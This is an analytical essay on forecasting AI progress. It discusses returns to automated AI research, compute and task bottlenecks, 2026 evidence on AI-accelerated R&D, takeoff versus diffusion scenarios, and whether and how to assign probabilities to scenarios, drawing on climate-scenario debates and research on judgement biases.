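Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. All three rows start at the same speed, so an observer who saw only the first doubling could not tell them apart. Close to the dividing line at r = 1, the forecasts differ only moderately. Ten doublings take 5.9 years at r = 0.95 and 4.3 years at r = 1.05, a difference most plans could accommodate. The gaps become large when r is further from 1, or after more doublings.

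At r = 1.2, the doublings in the model shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 4.6 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this result, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real process does that, so some limit has to stop it. The researchers are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, a weaker condition in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any increase in outside inputs such as people or chips. Such an acceleration would still matter a great deal even if it ended after a few doublings.

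The model measures how much AI software improves, not how much the world changes. A thousandfold gain in efficiency lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of a system, or build one that would have needed a thousand times as much computing power with the old software. A thousand copies of a system that is mediocre at chemistry may not make a great discovery, and if they do find a drug, doctors still have to test it on patients.

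The model also starts at the point where AI can already do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI progress feeds back into research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Increasing efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, while increasing capability lets them do new kinds of work. The simple model includes only efficiency, so it can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

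### How large are the returns?

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, which puts r at 1, the dividing line. They chose these round figures from a wide range and don't claim that r is exactly 1. Other estimates they list would give quite different values.

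Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of the main training stage grows 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If inputs triple each year, this implies an r of about 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows 3.5 times a year, which implies an r of 1.1, and a 2026 estimate by Ho of ten times a year implies 2.1. The growth of inputs is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, so outsiders can't weight the three correctly.

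Two studies from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, made this parameter central to the debate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past returns to software research that an acceleration at fixed computing power is a real possibility. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated its size, using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

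Those percentages are judgements about very uncertain inputs. In the simple model, with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about 15 months at r = 3.6 and about 9,000 years at r = 0.4. The 9,000-year figure isn't a forecast, because people and new chips would become the main source of progress long before then. But the evidence on r doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether each doubling would take less time than the last or more.

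Sceptics often point out that ideas become harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research, and studies of software have found the same. This is good evidence that progress would slow if the amount of research stayed constant, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling needs 78% more research than the last. Progress could still speed up if AI supplied the extra research faster than the difficulty rose. Older industries lacked this feedback because their discoveries didn't create more researchers.

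### Chips, slow experiments and human tasks

Even if r is above 1, a shortage of something else, most likely computing power, could slow the research. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers and no new chips would have a very long queue for experiments. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

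People who expect a fast acceleration reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. Better researchers may also need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and catch mistakes before starting a run.

This reply is persuasive if small experiments are informative, but they may not be. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that efficiency has grown faster in large models suggests that some improvements reach their full value only at large scale. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, small ones are a poor substitute. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to measure how easily companies can replace computing power with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest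 the simpler check of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the bottleneck would be computing power.

Experiments also take time. In the r = 1.2 example, the tenth doubling takes about nine weeks, which could be less than a single large training run. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. Software ten times as efficient could repeat a 100-day run in ten days, but the company would give up the better model that 100 days could have produced. Davidson, Denain and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers can also significantly improve a trained model without expensive retraining, for example by giving it better tools. Slow training would therefore limit the speed of an acceleration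 but might not prevent one.

Tasks that only people can do create a different kind of limit. If AI did 90% of research work instantly, the other 10% would take as long as before, and the whole process could go at most ten times as fast. Moving people into the remaining tasks would help for a while, but further progress in the automated 90% would then not make research any faster. Judging which research directions are worth pursuing is a common candidate for the work that stays human. The evidence is mixed. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that reviewers rate AI-generated research ideas highly, while another found that AI systems have weaknesses in both taste and execution.

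Uneven abilities could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already gets 50% of the maximum performance from a chip can only double its speed. A forecaster who measured progress during a spurt could see a real acceleration but be wrong to assume it would continue.

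All these objections take the number of chips as given. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they describe as a rough note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software feedback loop from two others, in which AI helps to design better chips and to produce more of them. Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to be slower than the software loop, although AI companies' growing budgets show that money already feeds back to some extent.

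Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, and progress accelerates when the sum is above 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops added 0.5, the total would be 1.1. An estimate of r below 1 therefore rules out acceleration from software alone, but not a slower kind that involves factories and power stations.

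### How hard are the last tasks?

How much work stays human depends on how difficult the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built the economic model behind Korinek's three scenarios around this question. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they treat as the amount of computation a task requires. As computing gets cheaper and AI improves, machines take over more complex tasks. The effect on the economy then depends largely on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity.

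In Korinek's business-as-usual scenario, the complexity of work has no upper limit, and enough work is very complex that automation never finishes. In his two AGI scenarios, complexity has a limit and wages eventually collapse. Wages can start to fall even before machines reach that limit if automation outpaces investment in the equipment that makes workers productive. A shortage of something nobody can manufacture, such as land or a rare mineral, could also slow the growth of output, and wages may then do even worse.

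These paths can look alike for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI takes over 5% of the original tasks every year in one world and 6.7% of the remaining tasks every year in another. After five years AI does 25% of tasks in the first world and 29% in the second, and after ten years it does half in both. After 20 years it does everything in the first world, while humans still do a quarter of the work in the second. Someone with only the first ten years of data would have no good way to tell which world they were in, yet wages and growth in the two worlds would eventually go in opposite directions.

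The same reasoning applies to AI research. If the hardest research tasks are only slightly harder than the ones AI already does, full automation could follow soon after partial automation. If a few are much harder, research could stay 90% automated for years, and until that changed it could go at most ten times faster. A scenario planner can vary how widely the tasks differ in difficulty from one scenario to the next, since different assumptions lead to different futures and we can't tell from today's data which is right.

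### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers: the returns to research, the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from more efficient software. The product has to be above 1. (The simple model above assumes that the second and third numbers multiply to exactly 1, because doubling A doubles the research.)

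Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. On their figures, gaining one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. With r at 1, the loop breaks even when each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, or about 60% of what is needed to break even. If companies stopped adding people and chips, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

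They call this calculation rough, and a different estimate of efficiency growth can reverse its conclusion. If efficiency grows ten times a year, as Ho estimates, and inputs still only triple, r is 2.1 and the break-even point falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be sustaining itself. But inputs have probably been growing faster recently too, so this may be the wrong comparison. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. Until companies publish better data on their inputs, the conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is only a reasonable guess.

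There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four times. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures measure different things, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Engineers may also write more code because it takes less effort, even when it isn't very useful. But all three figures show a large effect.

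Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is closer to a direct measure. It tracks the share of the company's AI R&D work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put this at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These findings are compatible because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real effect could be larger. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so someone outside the company would need to repeat the exercise before anyone relied on the exact share.

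Ramez Naam gives more weight to the absence of a visible acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is a useful check on figures about code, because an AI system can write most of a company's software and still fail at the research needed to decide what to write. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar split in companies' own tests. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. However, we would also expect flat results on hard tasks shortly before AI systems learned to do them, so these results are better evidence about the present than about the next two years.

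Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measure. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI agent can complete in half of its attempts. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month requires about three and a half doublings, so a forecast would put it roughly two years away at the older rate and ten months away at the newer one.

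In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. The measure therefore became less reliable just when it would have been most interesting to look for an acceleration. The tasks also have clear right answers, unlike much research.

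Progress could also speed up without any feedback from AI, because companies were spending far more on chips and staff over the same period. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher has to subtract the growth in inputs from the growth in results, as Cunningham and colleagues tried to do. The most reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence is that AI speeds up AI research substantially, that this effect is growing, and that progress still depends on companies adding people and chips. That is consistent with r being above or below 1. A forecaster who has to give one date can average over the possible speeds, but a planner also needs to know what each possibility looks like.

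### Fast takeoff and slow diffusion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of AI through the economy as companies, hospitals and governments adopt it. The feedback model describes takeoff but not diffusion, which has different causes. Sarma and colleagues point out that somebody can expect AGI very soon and still expect it to change the economy slowly. Factories have to install robots, regulators have to approve new products, and managers have to reorganise work to benefit from new technology. Workers or voters may also resist.

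By some measures, AI had spread slowly up to 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and people get a lot of value from chatbots that isn't reflected in that revenue. Executives may also be bad at forecasting a technology that changes every few months.

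Surveys of AI researchers seem to show a much longer delay. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to the time needed for deployment, but elsewhere they use it as an example of how much a question's wording affects the answer. If wording explains much of the gap, the gap is weak evidence about how long deployment takes.

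AI's effects could also come slowly because its abilities are too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI software from the broader ones that produce economic value. AI can practise optimising code and get better quickly because the results are easy to check. Good hospital management is much harder to check, and data about it is scarce. AI could therefore accelerate its own development, along with mathematics and programming, without becoming much better at most other jobs. If slow diffusion were the obstacle, governments could speed up adoption by changing regulations, but this would help little if the systems couldn't do the work.

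Takeoff and diffusion combine into four scenarios:

- **Fast takeoff and fast diffusion.** AI research accelerates and the results spread through the economy within a few years. Workers, courts and governments have very little time to adapt. *AI 2027* is closest to this combination.
- **Fast takeoff and slow diffusion.** A few companies have systems far beyond anything the public uses, while employment and productivity figures still look normal. A government that watches only economic statistics gets no warning. The systems could still be dangerous, since a cyberattack or a loss of control doesn't require most businesses to have adopted AI.
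- **Slow takeoff and fast diffusion.** AI improves at a pace that people can follow, but companies adopt each new system quickly. The main problems are lost jobs, falling wages and lost tax revenue, and governments can learn from each round of changes before the next.
- **Slow takeoff and slow diffusion.** AI develops like earlier technologies such as electricity, and institutions have decades to adjust. Korinek's business-as-usual scenario is like this, and so is CFG's Plateau.

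Most published scenario sets vary either when advanced AI arrives or how fast it is adopted, but not both. The IMF's vary the speed of adoption, while Korinek's vary the arrival of AGI and largely assume that the economy uses it once it can. Neither set clearly covers a fast takeoff with slow diffusion, in which the date of transformative AI depends heavily on whether it is defined by what AI can do or by the effects it has.

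## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

A planner who has described four combinations of takeoff and diffusion still has to decide how much effort to give each one. The obvious way is to estimate how likely each is, but many scenario writers refuse to. CFG considered it and decided against it, and Korinek gave only minimum probabilities. Scenario planners have better reasons for refusing than evasion, though it can look evasive to a forecaster, because a planner who never says how likely anything is can't be proved wrong.

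### Why many planners leave probabilities out

Much of the resistance to giving scenarios probabilities comes from Shell, whose planners generally avoided numerical ones. Pierre Wack wanted his scenarios there to change what managers took for granted about the oil business. If the planners had told managers that an oil shock had a 15% chance, the managers could have kept their plans for the other 85%. The same could happen in a ministry that receives three AI scenarios with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the staff have time to write only one plan, they will probably write it for the most likely scenario, which still has a 50% chance of being wrong.

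Probabilities also seem unsuited to detailed narratives. *AI 2027* makes so many specific claims that the chance that all of them come true is practically zero, and the same goes for any other story of that length. Knowing that one story has a one-in-a-million chance and another a one-in-ten-million chance doesn't help a planner.

Some problems may not allow a sound probability. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the results. The dispute over returns to AI research fits this description well. Lempert and colleagues also warn that people tend to treat any probability distribution as a fact about the world. A minister who reads that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance may forget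 that the figure was an average of five people's guesses.

### Why users end up with weights anyway

If the author gives no probabilities, readers usually supply their own. Someone who has just read a frightening scenario may treat it as the forecast, and a politician who prefers to do nothing can choose a scenario that requires no action.

Planners also have to divide their resources among scenarios. If an agency assigns 25 of its 100 analysts to each of four scenarios, it is treating the scenarios as equally deserving. The right split depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much the analysts could achieve in it.

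Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. The planners look for contingencies that are plausible, serious and demanding. This is a good reason to prepare before everyone agrees on a probability. But deciding whether to spend the next billion dollars on ships or vaccines still implies a view about what is likely, even if nobody writes it down.

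### What happened to the climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities two decades before AI strategists did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report assigned them no probabilities and denied that any was a "best guess". The IPCC selected six to illustrate the range and described them as "equally sound". In *2.2 Scenarios*, part of its next assessment, it explained that it had left out probabilities because nobody can rigorously assign them to assumptions about the distant future or to structural changes in society.

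The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in May 2001, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that we have to assess how likely global warming is before we can combat it. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Pittock, Jones and Mitchell then took Schneider's side in *Nature* with *Probabilities will help us plan for climate change*.

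According to Lempert and colleagues, supporters of probabilities feared that if experts offered none, decision-makers would make their own, politically motivated estimates. Opponents replied that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their values, so publishing numbers might not remove politics from the decision. The two sides also disagreed about the nature of emissions scenarios. Researchers can estimate how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide by comparing models with temperature records, but future emissions depend on inventions, population and political choices, and records of the twentieth century may be a poor guide to the twenty-first.

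Researchers later adopted a new set of scenarios that included one with very high emissions, RCP8.5. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* reports that RCP8.5's developers placed it at the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy, and attached no likelihood to it. The percentile means that about a tenth of those scenarios had higher emissions. It isn't a probability, because the scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures.

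Other people nevertheless began to use RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, called on them to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines lead to better policy. Shortly before, Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with the 3 to 5°C that people usually cited.

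Their article met several objections. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier piece. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this achieved much. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, defended the scenario itself. They found that its total emissions were within 1% of the historical record and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match with the record is weak evidence, because scenarios that differ greatly by 2100 can be almost identical in their first 15 years. The mid-century match is a better argument for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades, but it doesn't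 make the scenario a good guide to 2100.

The episode supports Schneider on one point. The authors refused to assign a likelihood, but users assigned one anyway, and it was badly wrong for the end of the century. The episode doesn't show that a stated probability would have prevented the mistake. Many readers of *AI 2027* went by the title despite the footnote about dates. A probability has to be as prominent as the story to affect how people use the scenario.

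Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues proposed a method that needs fewer probabilities. Analysts start with a policy and test it in thousands of simulated futures. They identify the futures in which it does badly and look for what those have in common. They consider probabilities only after this step, and only for the few uncertainties that could change the decision.

For example, suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if there is a fast takeoff, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth buying if the chance of a fast takeoff is more than 5%. If experts' estimates range from 10% to 60%, they can buy it without resolving their disagreement. If the estimates range from 1% to 20%, the disagreement affects the decision and deserves more research. Lempert and colleagues admit that this method is still subjective, since the analysts choose the models, the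 ranges and the policies to test. The method also helps less when there are few ways to hedge, because the planner then has to choose which future to prepare for.

### A story and the class of futures it stands for

A scenario's probability should be that of the class of futures it represents, so it is no objection that every detailed story has a probability near zero. In the airport example, the family needs to know the chance that the bridge will close for any reason, which is much higher than the chance that a lorry will overturn on it.

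A workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, shows the same distinction. Metaculus gave a broad description of one scenario, a lasting pause in AI development, and a group of participants wrote a concrete story for it. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year a terrorist cell uses a similar model to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning the largest training runs. China stays at least five years behind throughout.

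OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but Chinese developers were much less than five years behind, so the story as written is already false. A lasting pause is still possible because many other events could cause one. Scenario planners should therefore give a probability to a lasting pause in general rather than to this particular story.

The planner then has to decide how wide to make each class. A sensible rule is to put two futures in the same class if they call for roughly the same plan. A pause that follows a blackmail scandal may belong with one that follows a cyberattack, but a pause that every country observes probably doesn't belong with one that only one country observes, because in the second case AI development continues elsewhere.

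### How stories distort judgement

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since relations are suspended in both. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

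The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Nobody in Istanbul directly contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions. But in another of their experiments, 142 students saw both options together. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination, 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

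Breaking a class into parts can also raise its apparent probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. When students judged natural causes as a whole, they gave them 58% of deaths on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a possibility A against an alternative B by the support, s, that they can think of for each:

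P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A brings more support to mind, so s(A) rises although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

Tetlock (2005), in *Expert Political Judgment*, found a similar problem with scenario exercises. He asked experts to think through possible futures for Canada and Japan and how each could come about. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over one, when the total cannot logically exceed one. The exercises misled "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes forecast better in the rest of his research, but they were also more willing to take each new story seriously.

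Scaling such numbers down until they add up to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose someone starts with four futures at 25% each, then works through detailed stories about three of them and raises each of those to 45%. Scaling the new total of 160% back to 100% leaves the three at about 28% each and the fourth at about 16%, so the fourth loses more than a third of its probability only because nobody wrote a story about it.

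Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, found a benefit of the same open-mindedness. He asked business students for ranges they were confident would contain the true values of uncertain quantities, and the ranges generally widened after the students worked with scenarios. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, this is often an improvement. Scenarios make people take more possibilities seriously, which helps them set ranges but also leads them to assign probabilities that total more than 100% across a fixed set of outcomes.

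These experiments used short descriptions and modest exercises, and none involved AI. A long AI scenario probably distorts judgement at least as much, because each stage supplies a cause for the next. Readers can check for this distortion by writing down a probability for the class before reading the story, then asking what in the story justifies any change. A higher probability is reasonable if, for example, the reader thought no company could find enough electricity for the next training run and the story includes a realistic source. The probability should not change if the story has only made the outcome easier to picture.

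The opposite mistake, also common in arguments about AI, is to conclude that losing control of AI is an imaginary danger because one story about it contains an implausible step. Refuting that step rules out only one path. The critic still has to consider whether other paths lead to loss of control, and the person who believes in the danger has to show that they exist. Someone who expects everything to go well should face the same test. Published stories about rapid AI progress also outnumber those about a long stall, so planners who judge likelihood by how many stories they have read will give the stall too little weight.

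### How to weight the classes

The classes have to be mutually exclusive. It would make no sense to divide 100% between "an arms race", "a fast takeoff" and "AI arrives early", because all three could happen together. The classes also have to cover every possible future, which in practice means adding one for "none of these". Their weights then have to add up to one.

Estimating these weights through a chain of conditional questions, about how likely one thing is if another has happened, is easier than guessing them directly. The table uses the four combinations of takeoff and diffusion, with invented numbers and a horizon of 2050. The planner first gives a 10% chance to "none of these", which covers events such as a major war or a worldwide ban that would rule out every listed path. In the remaining 90% of cases, there is a 70% chance that AI takes over most AI research by 2050. If it does,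 there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff. Fast diffusion then has a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and a 50% chance after a slow one.

| Class | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.1 | 10.0% |
| AI does not take over research by 2050 | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27.0% |
| Fast takeoff, fast diffusion | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.6% |
| Fast takeoff, slow diffusion | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 17.6% |
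| Slow takeoff, fast diffusion | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 18.9% |
| Slow takeoff, slow diffusion | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 18.9% |

The weights add up to 100% automatically, and adding a condition can't make a scenario more likely, because it multiplies the weight by a number no larger than one. The method also handles causes that tend to occur together, which Kilian and colleagues' averages could not. Here the planner thinks diffusion would lag more often after a fast takeoff, so she uses two different conditional probabilities.

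People who disagree about the weights can find out which question they answer differently. If one of them gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance instead of 40%, the combined weight of the two fast-takeoff classes rises from 25% to 38%, the weights of the two slow-takeoff classes fall, and the first two rows stay the same. If better evidence about returns to research appears, the planner has to revise only the chance of a fast takeoff.

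The hardest probability to set is the chance that none of the listed scenarios happens. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about the values inside a model from uncertainty about whether the model includes the right things. For example, researchers who study fake videos in elections but leave out social media can't produce any scenario in which the videos spread there, however carefully they estimate everything else. Consulting people from other fields can reduce this second kind of uncertainty, but nobody can calculate how much is left.

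Planners will tend to give too little probability to the catch-all class for outcomes that no scenario covers, because a label without details brings few reasons to mind for expecting them. A reasonable check is to count how often events fell outside every scenario in old sets. A figure like 10% is only a rough guess, but leaving the class out gives it a probability of zero, which is certainly too low.

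Conditional questions can also include the planner's options. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. A forecast of 20% under present policy and 12% if governments tighten security at AI companies would be more useful. However, a conditional forecast can be accurate without measuring the policy's effect. If governments tighten security only after a serious theft, disaster might be more likely in the futures with tight security. The question should therefore specify how the policy comes about, for example that the government adopts it next year as a precaution.

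### Attempts to join stories and numbers

The two-day Metaculus workshop in 2023 was an early attempt to combine scenarios with forecasts of this kind. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute first described four possible worlds in 2030, based on how fast takeoff would be, whether one developer or several would lead, and whether companies and countries would cooperate. Experts then listed developments that would push the world toward each of these, ranked them, and turned about 20 of the most important into forecasting questions linked to possible policies.

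For example, the participants estimated the probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030. A developer qualified if it had done a training run using at least a tenth of the computing power used for the first transformative system. The median forecasts were 51% and 68%, depending on hardware policy. Policymakers need this sort of comparison, but it is not strong evidence about the policy. About 20 people attended, and an average of five or six answered each question, so one person changing their mind could have moved a median noticeably. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

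A forecast for 2030 also can't be checked until 2030. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) recommended clusters of short-term questions that together indicate which long-term scenario the world is approaching. For a scenario with fast takeoff and slow diffusion, the questions might include whether AI will lead more than half of the research at a major AI company by the end of next year, and whether national productivity growth will stay below 2%. Neither answer would be conclusive, but the answers to several such questions could change the probabilities assigned to the scenarios.

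Suppose this class has a weight of 20%, and one of the events has a 60% chance if the class is right and 30% otherwise. If the event happens, the weight rises to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 33%. The forecasters also build up a track record, though the Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on short-run questions does not show who is right about long-run risk. A planner has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two questions about progress in automated coding will usually have the same answer, so the second should change the weight less than the first.

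*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having insurance underwriters do the pricing. The idea comes from an American programme that insures against terrorism. In one exercise, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the details let each insurer work out which of its customers would be inside the contaminated area.

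Under the proposal, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about an AI catastrophe. One example is a terrorist who uses AI to design a cheap nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. Underwriters would estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened, while learning from real events. The agency would combine their estimates with earlier ones, publish the result and write another story.

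The simplest version of their model adds up the losses from all the catastrophes in a period. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each catastrophe, and N(t) is the number that happen by time t, total losses are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss from each. An event that happens on average once in 200 years and costs $40 billion adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. This lets a government compare dangers that are otherwise hard to put on one scale.

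Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write the stories to be independent of the people who price them. Tetlock's results suggest why this would help, since experts who have worked through a story tend to overestimate its chances. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that stories should contain plenty of detail about causes and about what could have prevented the disaster. That makes the losses easier to estimate but the probability harder. The American programme avoided this problem by asking insurers only for their losses. An attack at the exact corner and hour given in the story has almost no chance of happening, so an underwriter who had to give a probability would need to know which class of attack the story represented, which might be any radioactive bomb in Atlanta or in any large American city.

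If the agency did not define the classes, the totals could also be wrong. Two stories about nerve agents, one in a subway and one in an airport, might lead underwriters to price all AI-assisted chemical attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that probabilities can be added only if the events do not overlap, and that no set of stories can include events nobody has imagined. They support the method with a mathematical model, but a trial would be more convincing. Underwriters are good at pricing hurricanes partly because they have long records of claims, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

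### When a scenario changes what it describes

A published AI scenario, unlike a weather forecast, can make the events it describes more or less likely. This effect is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example of a prediction that helped make itself true. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was growing at a steady rate, and the semiconductor industry later used that rate as a target in its shared plans. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Similarly, a forecast of early AGI can attract the money and talent that bring AGI sooner. A story about an arms race could help start one if each government takes it as evidence of what the other is planning.

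A warning can also prevent the event it describes. *Intelligence Rising* and *AI 2027* may lead some officials to prepare for dangers they would otherwise have ignored. If disaster then doesn't happen, it will be hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or people prevented the disaster by acting on it.

Reflexivity can make it impossible to publish a correct probability. Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of occurring if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act, and they will act only if the published probability is at least 25%. A forecaster who publishes 30% reduces the true chance to 10%, and one who publishes 10% leaves it at 30%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional probabilities, 30% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act.

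Which of these a planner should use depends on what the planner controls. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the United States Climate Change Science Program, discusses this for emissions. Rapidly rising emissions may cause enough alarm that governments cut them, which would make the highest paths unlikely to last more than a few decades. A harbour designer can't influence global emissions, so they may reasonably give those paths less weight. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't do the same. If it left out the highest paths because it expected strict policies, and then concluded that strict policies were unnecessary, its conclusion would contradict its assumption.

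A hospital planning its staffing can count on governments to respond if AI starts to cause serious harm, and can factor that response into the probabilities it gives its scenarios. A government deciding whether to regulate AI needs a separate set of probabilities for each decision it might make, including doing nothing.

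## Can unlikely arrival dates add up to a likely outcome?

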